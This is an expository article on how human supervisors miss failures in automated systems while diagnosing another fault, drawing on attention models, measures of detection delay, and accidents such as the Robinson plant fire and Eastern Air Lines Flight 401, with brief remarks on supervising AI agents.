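# How well people monitor automated systems while diagnosing another fault

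## The double task of monitoring and diagnosing

Autopilots, reactor controls and, more recently, AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks under a person's supervision) do work that people once did by hand. A supervisor is still responsible for the result, and watches the system and steps in when needed. Monitoring means checking the system's state often enough to notice when it departs from what people intended it to do. It is rarely a supervisor's only duty. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a paper on control rooms in process plants, lists operators' typical duties as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and taking control actions.

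Fault diagnosis is working out what has gone wrong and why. It is fairly easy to combine with monitoring when the fault is in the system the supervisor is already watching, but hard when the fault is somewhere else. Suppose a cook leaves a pot on a hob with a thermostat that should hold it at a simmer, and water appears under the dishwasher. While the cook is trying to work out whether a hose has split or a drain is blocked, the thermostat sticks and the pot boils over. The textbook chapter *Executive Control* also uses a pot on the stove as an example of an unannounced task. No signal prompts the cook to turn down the heat, so the cook has to remember, and people often do such tasks late or never. The longer the person stays away, the more time the system has to drift and the more time the person has to forget about it.

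### A fire at a nuclear plant

On the evening of 28 March 2010, an electrical cable failed at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant in South Carolina and started a fire. The reactor shut down automatically. *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), a report by inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to the site, describes the evening's events almost minute by minute.

The pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant have seals, which two separate flows of water keep from overheating. One flow passes through a heat exchanger. At 18:52, as power switched from one supply to another, a valve closed and stopped that flow. The other flow comes from charging pumps, which were drawing on a small tank. When the level in that tank falls to 12.4 inches, a control circuit should switch the pumps to a much larger one. The level fell that far at 19:00, but the circuit failed to switch the pumps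 because of an earlier botched modification. Operators found the closed valve after 39 minutes. They found the failed switchover after 46 minutes, despite a low-level alarm, and by then the small tank had run dry. The seals kept their cooling only because the operators had reopened the valve six minutes before the second flow stopped.

One operator had spent about half an hour on the fire procedure, which has many steps for coordinating fire brigades and notifying people. The two operators left at the panels told the inspectors they had no third person to make independent checks. The shift manager and technical adviser, who should have kept an overview, were both busy reviewing which emergency level applied.

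This is an imperfect example of the double task in a control room. The switchover failed for reasons unconnected with the fire, but the valve closed because of the same electrical fault. The operator on the fire procedure was also organising the response to a known fire rather than diagnosing its cause.

Not every lapse that evening came from looking elsewhere. The reactor cooled faster than the plant's technical specifications allow, and the falling pressure set off an automatic safety injection. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that this happened "as operators focused on the fire". Yet the two operators at the panels told the NRC inspectors that they had assessed the cooling rate and found it consistent with their simulator training, so they had checked the rate but drawn the wrong conclusion. *Strategic Task Management*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*,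 warns more generally that accounts of accidents seldom establish whether a crew neglected a task because of poor training, stress, bad design or bad procedures.

### Four ways to miss the same failure

A smaller, invented case separates the explanations. An automatic valve keeps a tank topped up. It sticks at 3:00, a buzzer sounds at 3:05, and the supervisor notices at 3:20. The plant's log would show the same times in each of these versions:

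- The supervisor is in the fourth hour of a quiet shift with nothing else to do. Detection declines as a watch goes on, even without another task, and psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. They have known of it for more than seventy years, and trying harder does not reliably cure it.
- The valve has worked for two years, and the supervisor has slipped from checking it every five minutes to checking it every half hour. This is *complacency*: checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that failures go unnoticed. The word "warrant" matters, since two checks an hour may be quite enough for a dependable valve on a harmless tank.
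- A pump has tripped in another part of the plant, and the supervisor has been trying to find out why since 2:50. This may be *attentional tunnelling*: keeping attention on one display, hypothesis or task for longer than the cost of neglecting the others justifies.
- The supervisor was bent over a wiring diagram at 3:05 and did not hear the buzzer at all. Failing to notice an audible alert because another task has taken up one's attention is *inattentional deafness*. It can easily accompany tunnelling.

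Boredom, misplaced trust and absorption call for different remedies, and changing the circumstances can show which one is the cause. If the supervisor catches the stuck valve once somebody else takes over the pump, the cause was absorption. If a shorter shift helps, it was boredom from the long watch. If the supervisor starts checking properly after the valve has failed once or twice, it was misplaced trust.

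The definition of tunnelling comes from Wickens (2005), *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*. Under this definition, a missed failure is not enough to show that someone tunnelled. A supervisor who ignores a tank for twenty minutes to deal with a fire has done nothing wrong if the fire was the greater danger, so judging whether someone tunnelled requires an estimate of the harm the neglect could have caused. Wickens also draws the boundaries a little differently from the list above, counting complacency about automation among the conditions that produce tunnelling, along with fault management and certain kinds of display. The two can occur together, since a supervisor who trusts the valve will feel freer to stay with the pump. But complacency can occur without a second task, and people who do not trust the automation can still tunnel.

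*A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) describes two earlier experiments on inattentional deafness. In 2011, Macdonald and Lavie played an unexpected sound at the end of a series of visual tasks, and people missed it more often when the visual task was more perceptually demanding. Raveh and Lavie found much the same in 2015 with a sound that people were expecting. A buzzer therefore does not guarantee that a supervisor who is looking at something else will notice a second fault.

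### Pilots, autopilots and altitude

Much of the evidence comes from aviation. An autopilot has several modes, which determine what it controls. In one mode it holds an altitude. In another it holds only the aircraft's attitude, meaning the angles of its nose and wings to the horizon, so the aircraft can sink slowly even though the autopilot is working as designed. A pilot who mistakes the second mode for the first will see no reason to check the altitude.

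Air traffic controllers assign altitudes to keep aircraft apart. An *altitude deviation* is a departure from the assigned altitude. Many aircraft have an altitude alert. The crew set the assigned altitude on it, and a light or chime comes on when the aircraft strays by more than a fixed margin, typically a few hundred feet. *Strategic Task Management* describes altitude deviations through neglect as a major industry concern that was growing in the early 1990s.

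Airliners have two pilots, who divide the work. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the *pilot flying* as the one who controls the aircraft's path at any given time, by hand or through the autopilot. The *pilot monitoring* watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". According to an FAA advisory committee, the agency pressed for the change in 2003 because it made better sense to name pilots for what they do.

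A crew can handle the double task by dividing it, with one pilot working on the fault while the other maintains the flight path. AIN's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015) reported an FAA safety alert advising that a pilot flying who has to take on a distracting task should first hand over control aloud, and that the other pilot should accept it aloud. The FAA issued the alert after finding that airlines' manuals did not always clearly define the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. The arrangement fails if both pilots turn to the fault, as the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 did with a landing-gear problem in 1972.

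### Measuring a lapse

Researchers can put a number on poor monitoring in three ways, and each has its weakness.

*The share of failures missed* is the simplest measure, but it depends on a time limit. At Robinson the operators eventually found both failures, which gives a share of zero. With a limit of twenty minutes, the time that the NRC's analysts assumed the seals would last without cooling, the operators missed both. The share also tends to be based on very few events. Begault and colleagues point out that experimenters in a flight simulator can usually surprise a crew with an abnormal event only once per session, because afterwards the crew expect another. A study with twenty crews may therefore give only twenty chances to miss something.

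Begault and colleagues gave up the element of surprise to get many observations from each person. Participants memorised sequences of numbers or colours on a touchpad while listening for a call sign in a stream of spoken numbers, and they got feedback only on the memory task. The researchers treated a drop in the number of call signs detected as a sign of tunnelling. Unlike the supervisor of a reliable machine, however, the participants knew that the signal would come.

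*Detection delay* is the time between the start of a failure and the moment the supervisor notices it. For the switchover at Robinson, it was 46 minutes. Detection delay is more informative than a count of misses, but it is undefined for failures that nobody noticed, so averaging it over the noticed ones makes monitoring look better than it was. Readers need both the delay and the share of failures missed to judge the monitoring.

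*The size of the deviation when the supervisor notices it* is the measure closest to the harm. It is roughly the delay multiplied by the speed at which the system drifts. After two minutes, an aircraft sinking at 200 feet a minute is 400 feet low, and one sinking at 1,000 feet a minute is 2,000 feet low. At Robinson, the level in the small tank fell from 12.4 inches to two or three in the first twelve minutes, and most of the 46-minute delay came after that. *Executive Control* notes that a pilot can safely neglect a large aircraft in still air for longer than a light one in turbulence. Comparing deviations from two different systems is therefore a poor way to judge which supervisor was more attentive.

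All of these are measures of neglect. *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, notes that the usual behavioural measures of tunnelling are missed rare events and worse performance on the other tasks. Neither shows where the person's attention was, and a bored supervisor could produce the same results as one absorbed in a single task.

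### Being busy and looking for a fault

Workload is the total time and attention that a person's tasks demand. A crew's workload can be high even when nothing has failed. The FAA defines a high-workload environment as one in which the crew must prioritize among several demands, and gives the example of an instrument flight arriving or departing below 10,000 feet. Most experiments on divided attention have raised workload in this general sense, by adding tracking, arithmetic or radio calls. Their results may not apply to a supervisor who is diagnosing a fault.

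The kind of task may matter as well as the amount. *Executive Control* lists troubleshooting as a source of tunnelling separate from interesting tasks and realistic three-dimensional displays. The chapter also reports an analysis by Horrey and Wickens of studies on phoning while driving, which found that real conversations disrupted driving more than artificial tasks that imitated their mental demands but had no interesting content. Lavie's research, as Begault and colleagues summarise it, found that two kinds of load had opposite effects. Heavy demands on perception made people less likely to notice irrelevant things, while a load on working memory (the few items a person can keep in mind at once) made them more likely to. The difficulty of a task is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect monitoring.

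Diagnosis should be hard to leave for several reasons. People prefer to switch tasks at a natural stopping point, and a half-finished diagnosis offers few. They are also reluctant to drop a task when they would lose what they are holding in mind, which here is a set of possible causes and the checks already made. And nobody knows in advance how long a diagnosis will take. But a fault also makes people more alert. A supervisor who was dozing through a quiet shift may go back to the instruments because of the first fault and notice a second. Only a comparison can show which effect is stronger, and that comparison is hard to make. Begault and colleagues observe that crews respond to a realistic fault in so many different ways that one can hardly compare the crews with one another. An experimenter who wants clean data therefore has good reason to use arithmetic instead of a realistic fault.

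The evidence has three questions to answer:

1. Does another task harm monitoring? The test is to compare the same supervisors with and without one.
2. Does diagnosing a fault harm monitoring more than other tasks do? This takes a control task of similar difficulty and length that involves no fault. Without it, any harm from diagnosis could simply be the harm of being busy.
3. Does either result hold for people who supervise AI agents? An altimeter takes a glance. To find out whether an agent has gone astray, a supervisor may have to read through a long record of its actions, so each check costs more and is easier to put off while something else needs explaining.

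## What models of attention predict

A glance at an altimeter takes about a second, so a pilot could in principle look at it dozens of times during even a demanding diagnosis. Models of attention suggest why people often do not, and some can be used to estimate roughly how long a failure would go unnoticed.

### Deliberate control

*Executive Control* summarises a 1986 model by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice of how people select their next action. In this model, people store routine thoughts and actions as programs called schemas. What they see and hear activates some of these schemas, and incompatible ones suppress each other until one takes over. This competition is enough to make a practised driver brake at a red light. When nothing in the surroundings triggers the right action, people need the *supervisory attentional system*, which holds current goals in working memory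 and strengthens the schemas that serve them. People also use this system to plan long sequences and to come up with new behaviour.

Diagnosis needs this system almost throughout. The supervisor has to think of possible causes, work out what each would imply, choose a test and remember which causes earlier tests ruled out. Monitoring needs the system only briefly, but while diagnosis is using it. If an autopilot lets the aircraft lose height gradually, nothing prompts the pilot to check, so this system has to supply the intention. The model therefore predicts that diagnosis will disrupt unprompted checks more than habitual ones triggered by a cue. A pilot who always reads the altimeter when a controller calls should keep doing so, but may drop the checks that nothing prompts.

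Prospective memory is remembering to do something later without a prompt. In *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (2006), Dismukes speculates that people struggle to keep the goal of monitoring in mind when repeated inspections find nothing. Once the goal has slipped from working memory, something has to bring it back. Dismukes and Dodhia tested how much a cue helps. Their participants answered blocks of exam-style questions. Sometimes a different block abruptly replaced the current one, and participants had to remember to return to the old block afterwards. They did so 48% of the time. A four-second pause at the start of the interruption raised this to 65%, and a message announcing the end of the interruption raised it to 90%. These percentages do not apply to a cockpit, because returning once to an unfinished quiz differs from checking an instrument every minute. But they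 do suggest that people can forget a task they intend to resume, and a silent autopilot gives no message to remind them.

Breaking off a diagnosis also causes delays. Jersild showed in 1927 that even alternating between adding three and subtracting three slows people down. Giving people time to prepare reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. Switching is slower still when another task is loading working memory, as a diagnosis does. Returning to the interrupted task can cause a much longer delay than the switch itself. *Executive Control* cites a 2002 study by Miller in which some interrupted people had to restart their task from the beginning.

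### Separate resources

Multiple resource theory deals with capacity. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), argues that people have several limited pools of mental resources. Two tasks interfere more when they are demanding and when they draw on the same pools. He distinguishes the pools along four dimensions:

- *Stage:* perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
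- *Code:* spatial material uses different resources from verbal material.
- *Modality:* sight uses different resources from hearing.
- *Visual channel:* focal vision, which people use for reading and recognising symbols, is separate from ambient vision, which picks up orientation and movement across the whole visual field.

A simple version of the model scores each of two tasks 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. It adds a point for every dimension on which the tasks overlap, so the total runs from 0 to 8. For example, a pilot who is studying a wiring diagram (difficult) and has to read a pointer on an altimeter (easy) has a demand score of 3. Both tasks involve the same processing stage (perception and thought), spatial material, sight and focal vision, so the four overlaps raise the total to 7. If a recorded voice reads out the altitude in words instead, the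 tasks share only the processing stage and the total falls to 4.

Horrey and Wickens compared the scores with results from a driving simulator. Across nine combinations of road and secondary task, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. The total score estimates how much two tasks should interfere, but not which one people will do worse. That depends on how people divide their resources, which Wickens calls the allocation policy.

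The two theories make different predictions about a voice that reads out the altitude only when the pilot presses a button. Under multiple resource theory it should help, because the pilot's hearing is free. Under Norman and Shallice's model an absorbed pilot is unlikely to think of pressing the button. Both theories predict that a voice that speaks without being asked should help. Multiple resource theory gives a diagnosis the same interference score as any other difficult task that uses the same resources. In Norman and Shallice's model, however, a diagnosis should disrupt monitoring more than a familiar task of equal difficulty, because the person has to plan every step.

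Wickens's multiple resource theory is compatible with Norman and Shallice's model. Wickens accepts that people often allocate attention badly, gives cognitive tunnelling as an example, and links allocation to the "central executive", which is closely related to Norman and Shallice's supervisory system. Norman and Shallice's model is more useful for predicting whether a supervisor will attempt both tasks, and multiple resource theory for predicting how well a supervisor who attempts both will do.

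### Where the eyes go

Wickens also developed a model of where people look, known as SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA simulation of pilots and give the formula as

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability of looking at an *area of interest*, such as a display or a window. The capital letters on the right describe the area and what is happening there, and the lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person's attention.

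- **Salience (S)** is how strongly an event catches the eye. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. A display with no such event has no salience.
- **Effort (EF)** is the work of moving the eyes and head. They divide the angle from the current point of gaze by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1. Effort is the only term that makes a glance less likely.
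- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often the person expects something to change there. The simulation uses the rate of events as a stand-in, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Value (V)** is the importance of each task multiplied by the display's relevance to it, added up over all the tasks. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. The front window then scores 0.5 and the main flight display only 0.08.

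An example with invented numbers shows why pilots seldom check a reliable autopilot. Suppose all the weights are 1, nothing is flashing, and the pilot is looking at a panel with an open fault, 45 degrees away from the altimeter. Looking at the panel takes no effort. Its expectancy is 1, because every test may change a reading, and its value is 0.67, so its score is 1.67. The altimeter has the maximum value of 1, but looking at it takes an effort of 0.5, and its expectancy is 0 because the pilot believes the autopilot is holding the altitude. Its score is therefore 0.5, less than a third of the panel's, although it is the more important display. If the aircraft starts to sink, the expectancy stays at 0 until the pilot finds out that the altitude is changing.

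Because the formula adds its terms, an important display always attracts some attention. If the formula multiplied expectancy by value, as an expected-value calculation does, the altimeter would attract no glances.

SEEV has predicted routine scanning well. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that the model explained more than 90% of the variation in how pilots of light aircraft divided their looking time, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. They then extended it to predict whether pilots would notice an unexpected event, counting the event as missed if the simulated eyes did not reach it within 7.5 seconds. Across six conditions, the predicted miss rates had a correlation of 0.73 with pooled results from flight simulators, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate.

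In one simulation, a pilot monitoring a traffic display missed a surprising event outside the window 52% of the time, and 83% of the time when the researchers added an engine failure. They represented the failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view or attention. The increase therefore shows how much harm such narrowing could do, but it isn't evidence that a fault narrows a real pilot's attention. The simulation also had only one pilot.

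### Staying with a task

*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) adapts SEEV into a model called STOM (strategic task overload management). STOM predicts when people will switch tasks if they are too busy to do two at once and must repeatedly choose between staying and switching. Across 25 estimates pooled from earlier experiments, people stayed with their current task about 60% of the time. Many of those experiments had told participants to switch at random between two tasks, which should have given 50%.

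In the model, a waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient. Checking an autopilot is easy and important, but it is dull, and nothing draws attention to it. Its importance may not be enough to make people check. In experiments by Gutzwiller, people favoured an easy, salient task over one they rated as more interesting and more important.

The 60% preference alone cannot account for long absorption. In STOM, a person decides whether to stay or switch about every 0.7 seconds, so someone with a 60% chance of staying would leave after less than two seconds on average. An average stay of a minute needs a chance of about 99%. The diagnosis itself would have to provide nearly all of the reason to stay, and the evidence that it does is thin. Wickens and colleagues cite studies of interruptions in which the difficulty of the current task did not affect switching,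 but also an experiment in which people switched less often when the tasks were harder. They had too little data to estimate a weight for interest. STOM can therefore describe a supervisor who is stuck on a fault, but it cannot yet predict how long this will last.

### Gaps between glances

Gaps between glances can be long enough for a pilot to miss a dangerous descent. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft 2,000 feet above the ground starts to sink at 1,000 feet a minute, giving the pilot 120 seconds to notice. The pilot looks at the altimeter once a minute on average, and a glance is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. The gaps then follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 seconds, and the chance of no glance within 120 seconds is e⁻², or about 14%. If a second pilot looks just as often, and independently of the first, the chance that neither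 looks in time is e⁻⁴, or about 2%.

The irregularity matters as much as the average. A pilot who looked exactly once every 60 seconds would always look in time.

Pilots can also look at a display without noticing a problem. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment in a Boeing 747 simulator in which the autopilot was in a mode that would not start the planned descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure that the right mode was set in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. If each glance in the example has an even chance of revealing the descent, glances that reveal it come every 120 seconds on average, and the chance of missing it rises to e⁻¹, or 37%. A pilot who misunderstands the display may miss the descent at every glance.

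Diagnosis may stop the glances altogether. If the pilot does not look at the altimeter for 240 seconds and the descent starts at a random moment in that period, there is a 50% chance that it starts in the first 120 seconds and goes unseen for the full 120 seconds. A second pilot who is absorbed in the same fault for the same four minutes does not reduce this chance, because the 2% figure depended on the two pilots looking independently.

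But the break matters only if the second failure happens during it. Suppose a pilot watches the altimeter constantly for an hour except for one 240-second break. A descent that starts at a random moment in the hour has a 3% chance of starting during the dangerous first half of the break. This pattern is safer than glancing at the altimeter once a minute throughout the hour. Breaks become much more dangerous when the first fault makes a second failure more likely, as the electrical fault at Robinson did, or when work on the first fault disturbs the autopilot.

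### One person and several machines

Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a formula called *fan-out* to estimate how many machines one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get it ready for another such period. With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, one person can handle six machines. After attending to one machine, the supervisor spends two minutes on each of the other five and returns to the first just as its ten minutes run out.

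Now suppose one machine develops a fault that takes 25 minutes to diagnose. By the end of the diagnosis, all five machines are at least 15 minutes overdue for attention. The machine that the supervisor attended to last had ten minutes left when the diagnosis began, so it is 15 minutes overdue. The next in line had two minutes left, so it is 23 minutes overdue.

Giving the supervisor fewer machines does not solve this problem. A supervisor with only two machines, far below the limit of six, would still leave the second at least 15 minutes overdue while diagnosing the first. The formula assumes that every interaction is short, so it does not cover a long diagnosis, however much spare time the supervisor usually has. To avoid the delay, the supervisor would have to interrupt the diagnosis or hand the other machines to somebody else. The same applies to a person running several AI agents, if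 anyone can estimate how long each agent can safely go unchecked.

The formula also leaves out the time people lose when they switch tasks. *Executive Control* reports that pilots lost more than a second when they switched between two simulated unmanned aircraft. That is trivial next to a 25-minute diagnosis, but a supervisor may need much longer to work out what a neglected machine has been doing.

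### When rare checking is sensible

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Checking takes time away from other work, so the best schedule for a very reliable system may include few checks. A supervisor who follows that schedule will still miss some failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's 2000 complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

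A supervisor can check an automated system at the best possible intervals and still be scored as missing most failures. Suppose each check causes a loss of c, an unnoticed failure causes a loss of h a minute, and failures come once every N minutes on average. A supervisor who checks every T minutes loses c/T a minute to checking. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so delays add a loss of hT/(2N) a minute. The total is lowest when T = √(2cN/h). If c is 1 unit, h is 10 units a minute and the system fails once every 2,000 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes. If an experimenter counted every failure not noticed within five minutes as a miss, this supervisor would miss three-quarters of them.

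It is also reasonable for people to check an automated system somewhat less often while diagnosing another fault. If looking away from a half-finished diagnosis makes each check four times as disruptive, the best interval between checks doubles to 40 minutes.

One reply is that supervisors rarely know the failure rate. A system that fails once every 2,000 minutes on average has a 37% chance of running for 2,000 minutes without failing. A faultless run of that length is therefore weak evidence that the system is a hundred times more reliable, as it would have to be to justify checking every 200 minutes instead of every 20. Also, when a glance takes a second and a missed descent could kill everyone on board, only extraordinary reliability could justify long gaps between checks.

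*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's checking directly with the best schedule instead of counting misses. It models a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In the model, the best schedule did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking less. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others. But those people became more efficient over time, and the researchers concluded that complacency did not fit this improvement, even though the monitoring had been poor overall.

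## Accidents in which crews were working on another fault

The best-known accident of this kind is the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami in 1972. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could follow the crew's lapse almost second by second because the aircraft carried a voice recorder and a new type of flight recorder that stored 62 measurements. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) remains the main account.

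### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

The Lockheed L-1011 had been in service for four months when it left New York on the evening of 29 December with 163 passengers and 13 crew. When the crew lowered the landing gear to land at Miami, the green light that would confirm the nose gear was down and locked did not come on. The captain raised and lowered the gear again, but the light stayed off. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew out over the Everglades. The night was clear but moonless, and there were few lights on the ground to help them judge their height.

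Four people were in the cockpit: the captain, the first officer (who was flying), the second officer (the flight engineer), and an Eastern maintenance specialist in the observer's seat. At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer pulled out the lens assembly of the unlit light, and it jammed when he tried to put it back. The rest took about five minutes:

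- **23:37:08.** The captain told the second officer to go down into a bay below the cockpit, where an optical sight gives a view of the nose gear.
- **23:37:24, 288 seconds before impact.** The aircraft lurched slightly downwards and began to sink at about 200 feet a minute. It lost 100 feet before the nose came up again, about 30 seconds later. In the meantime a controller had asked the crew to turn west.
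- **23:38:56 to 23:41:05.** The captain and first officer discussed how the lens assembly might have gone in wrongly.
- **23:39:32, 160 seconds before impact.** The first of several reductions in engine power started the final descent.
- **23:40:38.** A chord sounded for half a second, because the aircraft was now 250 feet below its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or raised the nose.
- **Shortly after 23:41.** The second officer put his head back into the cockpit and said that it was too dark to see the gear. The maintenance specialist went down to help him.
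- **23:41:40.** The controller, who had just seen a reading of 900 feet on his radar display, asked how things were "comin' along out there". The crew asked to turn back, and he gave them a heading.
- **23:42:05.** The first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Two seconds later he asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet.
- **23:42:12.** The aircraft hit the ground in a left bank.

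The nose gear had been down and locked all along, and both bulbs in the light had burned out.

The detection delay was 153 seconds from the first reduction in power, or 87 seconds from the chord. When the first officer spoke, the crew had seven seconds left before impact. At the 3,000 feet a minute their instruments registered on impact, the aircraft would descend about 350 feet in that time.

Accounts of the accident give different death tolls. The NTSB counted 99 deaths (94 passengers and five crew). Two more people died of their injuries more than seven days after the crash, bringing the total to 101, but the regulations of the time required the Board to classify their injuries as "nonfatal". The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later web page about the accident, gives 112 deaths in its introduction but repeats the NTSB's figures further down.

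### Recordings and inferences

The voice recorder picked up the altitude alert, but nobody in the cockpit commented on it, and the flight recorder registered no correction. The NTSB concluded from this that the crew "did not hear" the alert. Inattentional deafness would explain the lack of response, but a pilot might also have heard the chord without connecting it with the altitude, or meant to look in a moment and forgotten. The Board had been more cautious in a letter to the FAA two months before the final report, writing that the recording contained no evidence that the crew heard the warning.

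The loss of altitude hold is also an inference, though a better supported one. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel was enough to release this autopilot's altitude hold. The autopilot then stayed on but held only the aircraft's attitude. No warning sounded. One light went out, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from a panel in front of each pilot. Analysis of the flight recording showed the autopilot was in this mode for the last 288 seconds. The Board thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. It said the lurch came at the same moment as his order, although its own timeline has an order 16 seconds earlier.

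The Board ruled out the automatic throttle as the cause of the loss of power and considered whether a pilot had bumped the levers with an arm. It thought it more likely that one or both pilots had reduced power on purpose because the aircraft was going faster than they wanted. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the crew did not monitor the flight instruments during the final descent until seconds before impact, since a pilot who slows an aircraft because it is too fast has looked at the airspeed indicator. If the Board was right about the throttles, the crew still glanced at the instruments, but at the wrong one, and corrected the speed while believing that the autopilot was holding the altitude.

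The crew corrected the first loss of 100 feet just after the controller had asked for a new heading, which the first officer had to set on the autopilot's control panel. He noticed the second descent 18 seconds after the controller had given him another heading. They missed the chord between these two instructions, when nothing required either pilot to look at that panel. This timing fits Norman and Shallice's prediction about prompted and unprompted checks, but two instances in one flight could easily be a coincidence.

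### Several causes

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments for the final four minutes and to notice the descent in time, which it attributed to preoccupation with the nose-gear light. The Board also wrote that the accident "was not the final consequence of a single error", and its report describes at least four other conditions that mattered, though people often retell the accident as the story of a crew distracted by a light bulb.

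Nobody was assigned to watch the flight path. The first officer was flying while struggling with the lens, and the captain was helping him and giving orders to the others. Company training required one pilot to monitor the aircraft's progress at all times, and the Board found that the captain had not ensured this. The FAA suggests that he could have flown the aircraft himself, left the light to the first officer and sent the second officer to the sight. The other two could then have worked on the problem without endangering the flight.

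*The autopilot changed mode too easily, and the crew did not know it.* Eastern's procedures forbade pilots to fly in the mode that holds only the attitude, so they had little experience of it. The Board found that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in this mode. If altitude hold had stayed on, the autopilot would have raised the nose when the power was reduced, and the aircraft would probably have stayed near 2,000 feet even with the crew inattentive. The pitch computers of the two autopilots released altitude hold at different forces, so in some circumstances the first officer's panel could still show "ALT" after altitude hold had disengaged. The Board thought the crew were using the autopilot on which this could not happen.

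*The alert was easy to miss.* It lasted half a second. The L-1011 also had an amber light that flashed for as long as the aircraft was off its altitude, but on Eastern's aircraft this light did not work below 2,500 feet. The FAA points out that a training film about the accident shows the light flashing, which could lead viewers to think the crew missed two warnings instead of one.

The check took longer than it should have. Using the sight at night required a lamp in the wheel well, and its switch was in the cockpit, out of reach of the person at the sight. The second officer looked twice and saw only darkness. The Board did not know whether anyone had turned the lamp on, but it concluded that the failed inspection added to the crew's distraction.

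The controller might also have saved the aircraft by asking about its altitude. He had no duty to ask and was handling five other flights. His equipment was known to show false altitudes for up to three radar sweeps, and the crew's prompt, calm answer reassured him.

The crew's absorption in the light explains why the descent went on for so long, but not why it began. Its effect also cannot be separated from that of misplaced trust in the autopilot. The Board remarked that crews relied more on such equipment as it became more reliable, and that pilots had testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected.

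### Three later accidents

Investigators reached similar conclusions about three later flights, although what the crews missed, and how, differed a good deal.

| Flight | Fault | What the crew lost track of | For how long | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United 173 (1978) | Landing gear that might not have locked | Time left before the fuel ran out | 16 minutes after the flight engineer's warning | The captain failed to monitor the fuel properly or to respond to his crew's warnings |
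| China Airlines 006 (1985) | An engine that had lost power | Bank angle and position of the control wheel | Up to 3 minutes 40 seconds | The captain was preoccupied with the fault and relied too much on the autopilot |
| Adam Air 574 (2007) | A faulty navigation system | Bank angle and descent | About the last two minutes | The pilots were preoccupied with the fault and did not monitor the instruments adequately |

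On 28 December 1978, United 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear went down with a loud thump and a jolt. Only the nose gear's green light came on. The crew circled near the airport for about an hour, until the engines ran out of fuel. Ten people died. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the captain was inattentive because he was preoccupied with the landing gear and with preparing for an emergency landing. The NTSB added that the other two crew members either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was or did not convey their concern to him successfully.

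The crew looked at the fuel gauges, but the captain overestimated how much fuel would be left later. AVweb's *Close-Up*, which reprints much of the report, records at least six remarks about fuel in the last half hour of the flight. At 17:50, just after the gauges had shown 5,000 pounds, the captain told the flight engineer to prepare figures for a landing in about 15 minutes with three or four thousand pounds remaining. The NTSB estimated that the aircraft was burning 220 pounds a minute, so 15 minutes would use 3,300 pounds and leave 1,700. The flight engineer objected that this would "really run us low on fuel". At 18:02, when the aircraft was five nautical miles from the airport, the flight engineer said that they had about three thousand pounds "and that's it". The captain replied with instructions about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on landing, and the aircraft flew away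 from the airport again.

The crew could have calculated when they would run out of fuel by dividing the fuel on board by the burn rate. They had 13,334 pounds when the delay began, enough for about 61 minutes. They reported the gear problem at 17:12, and at 18:13 the captain said that all the engines were failing. At 18:10, with engines already failing, he was still giving the gear some of his attention and asked the flight engineer to reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on.

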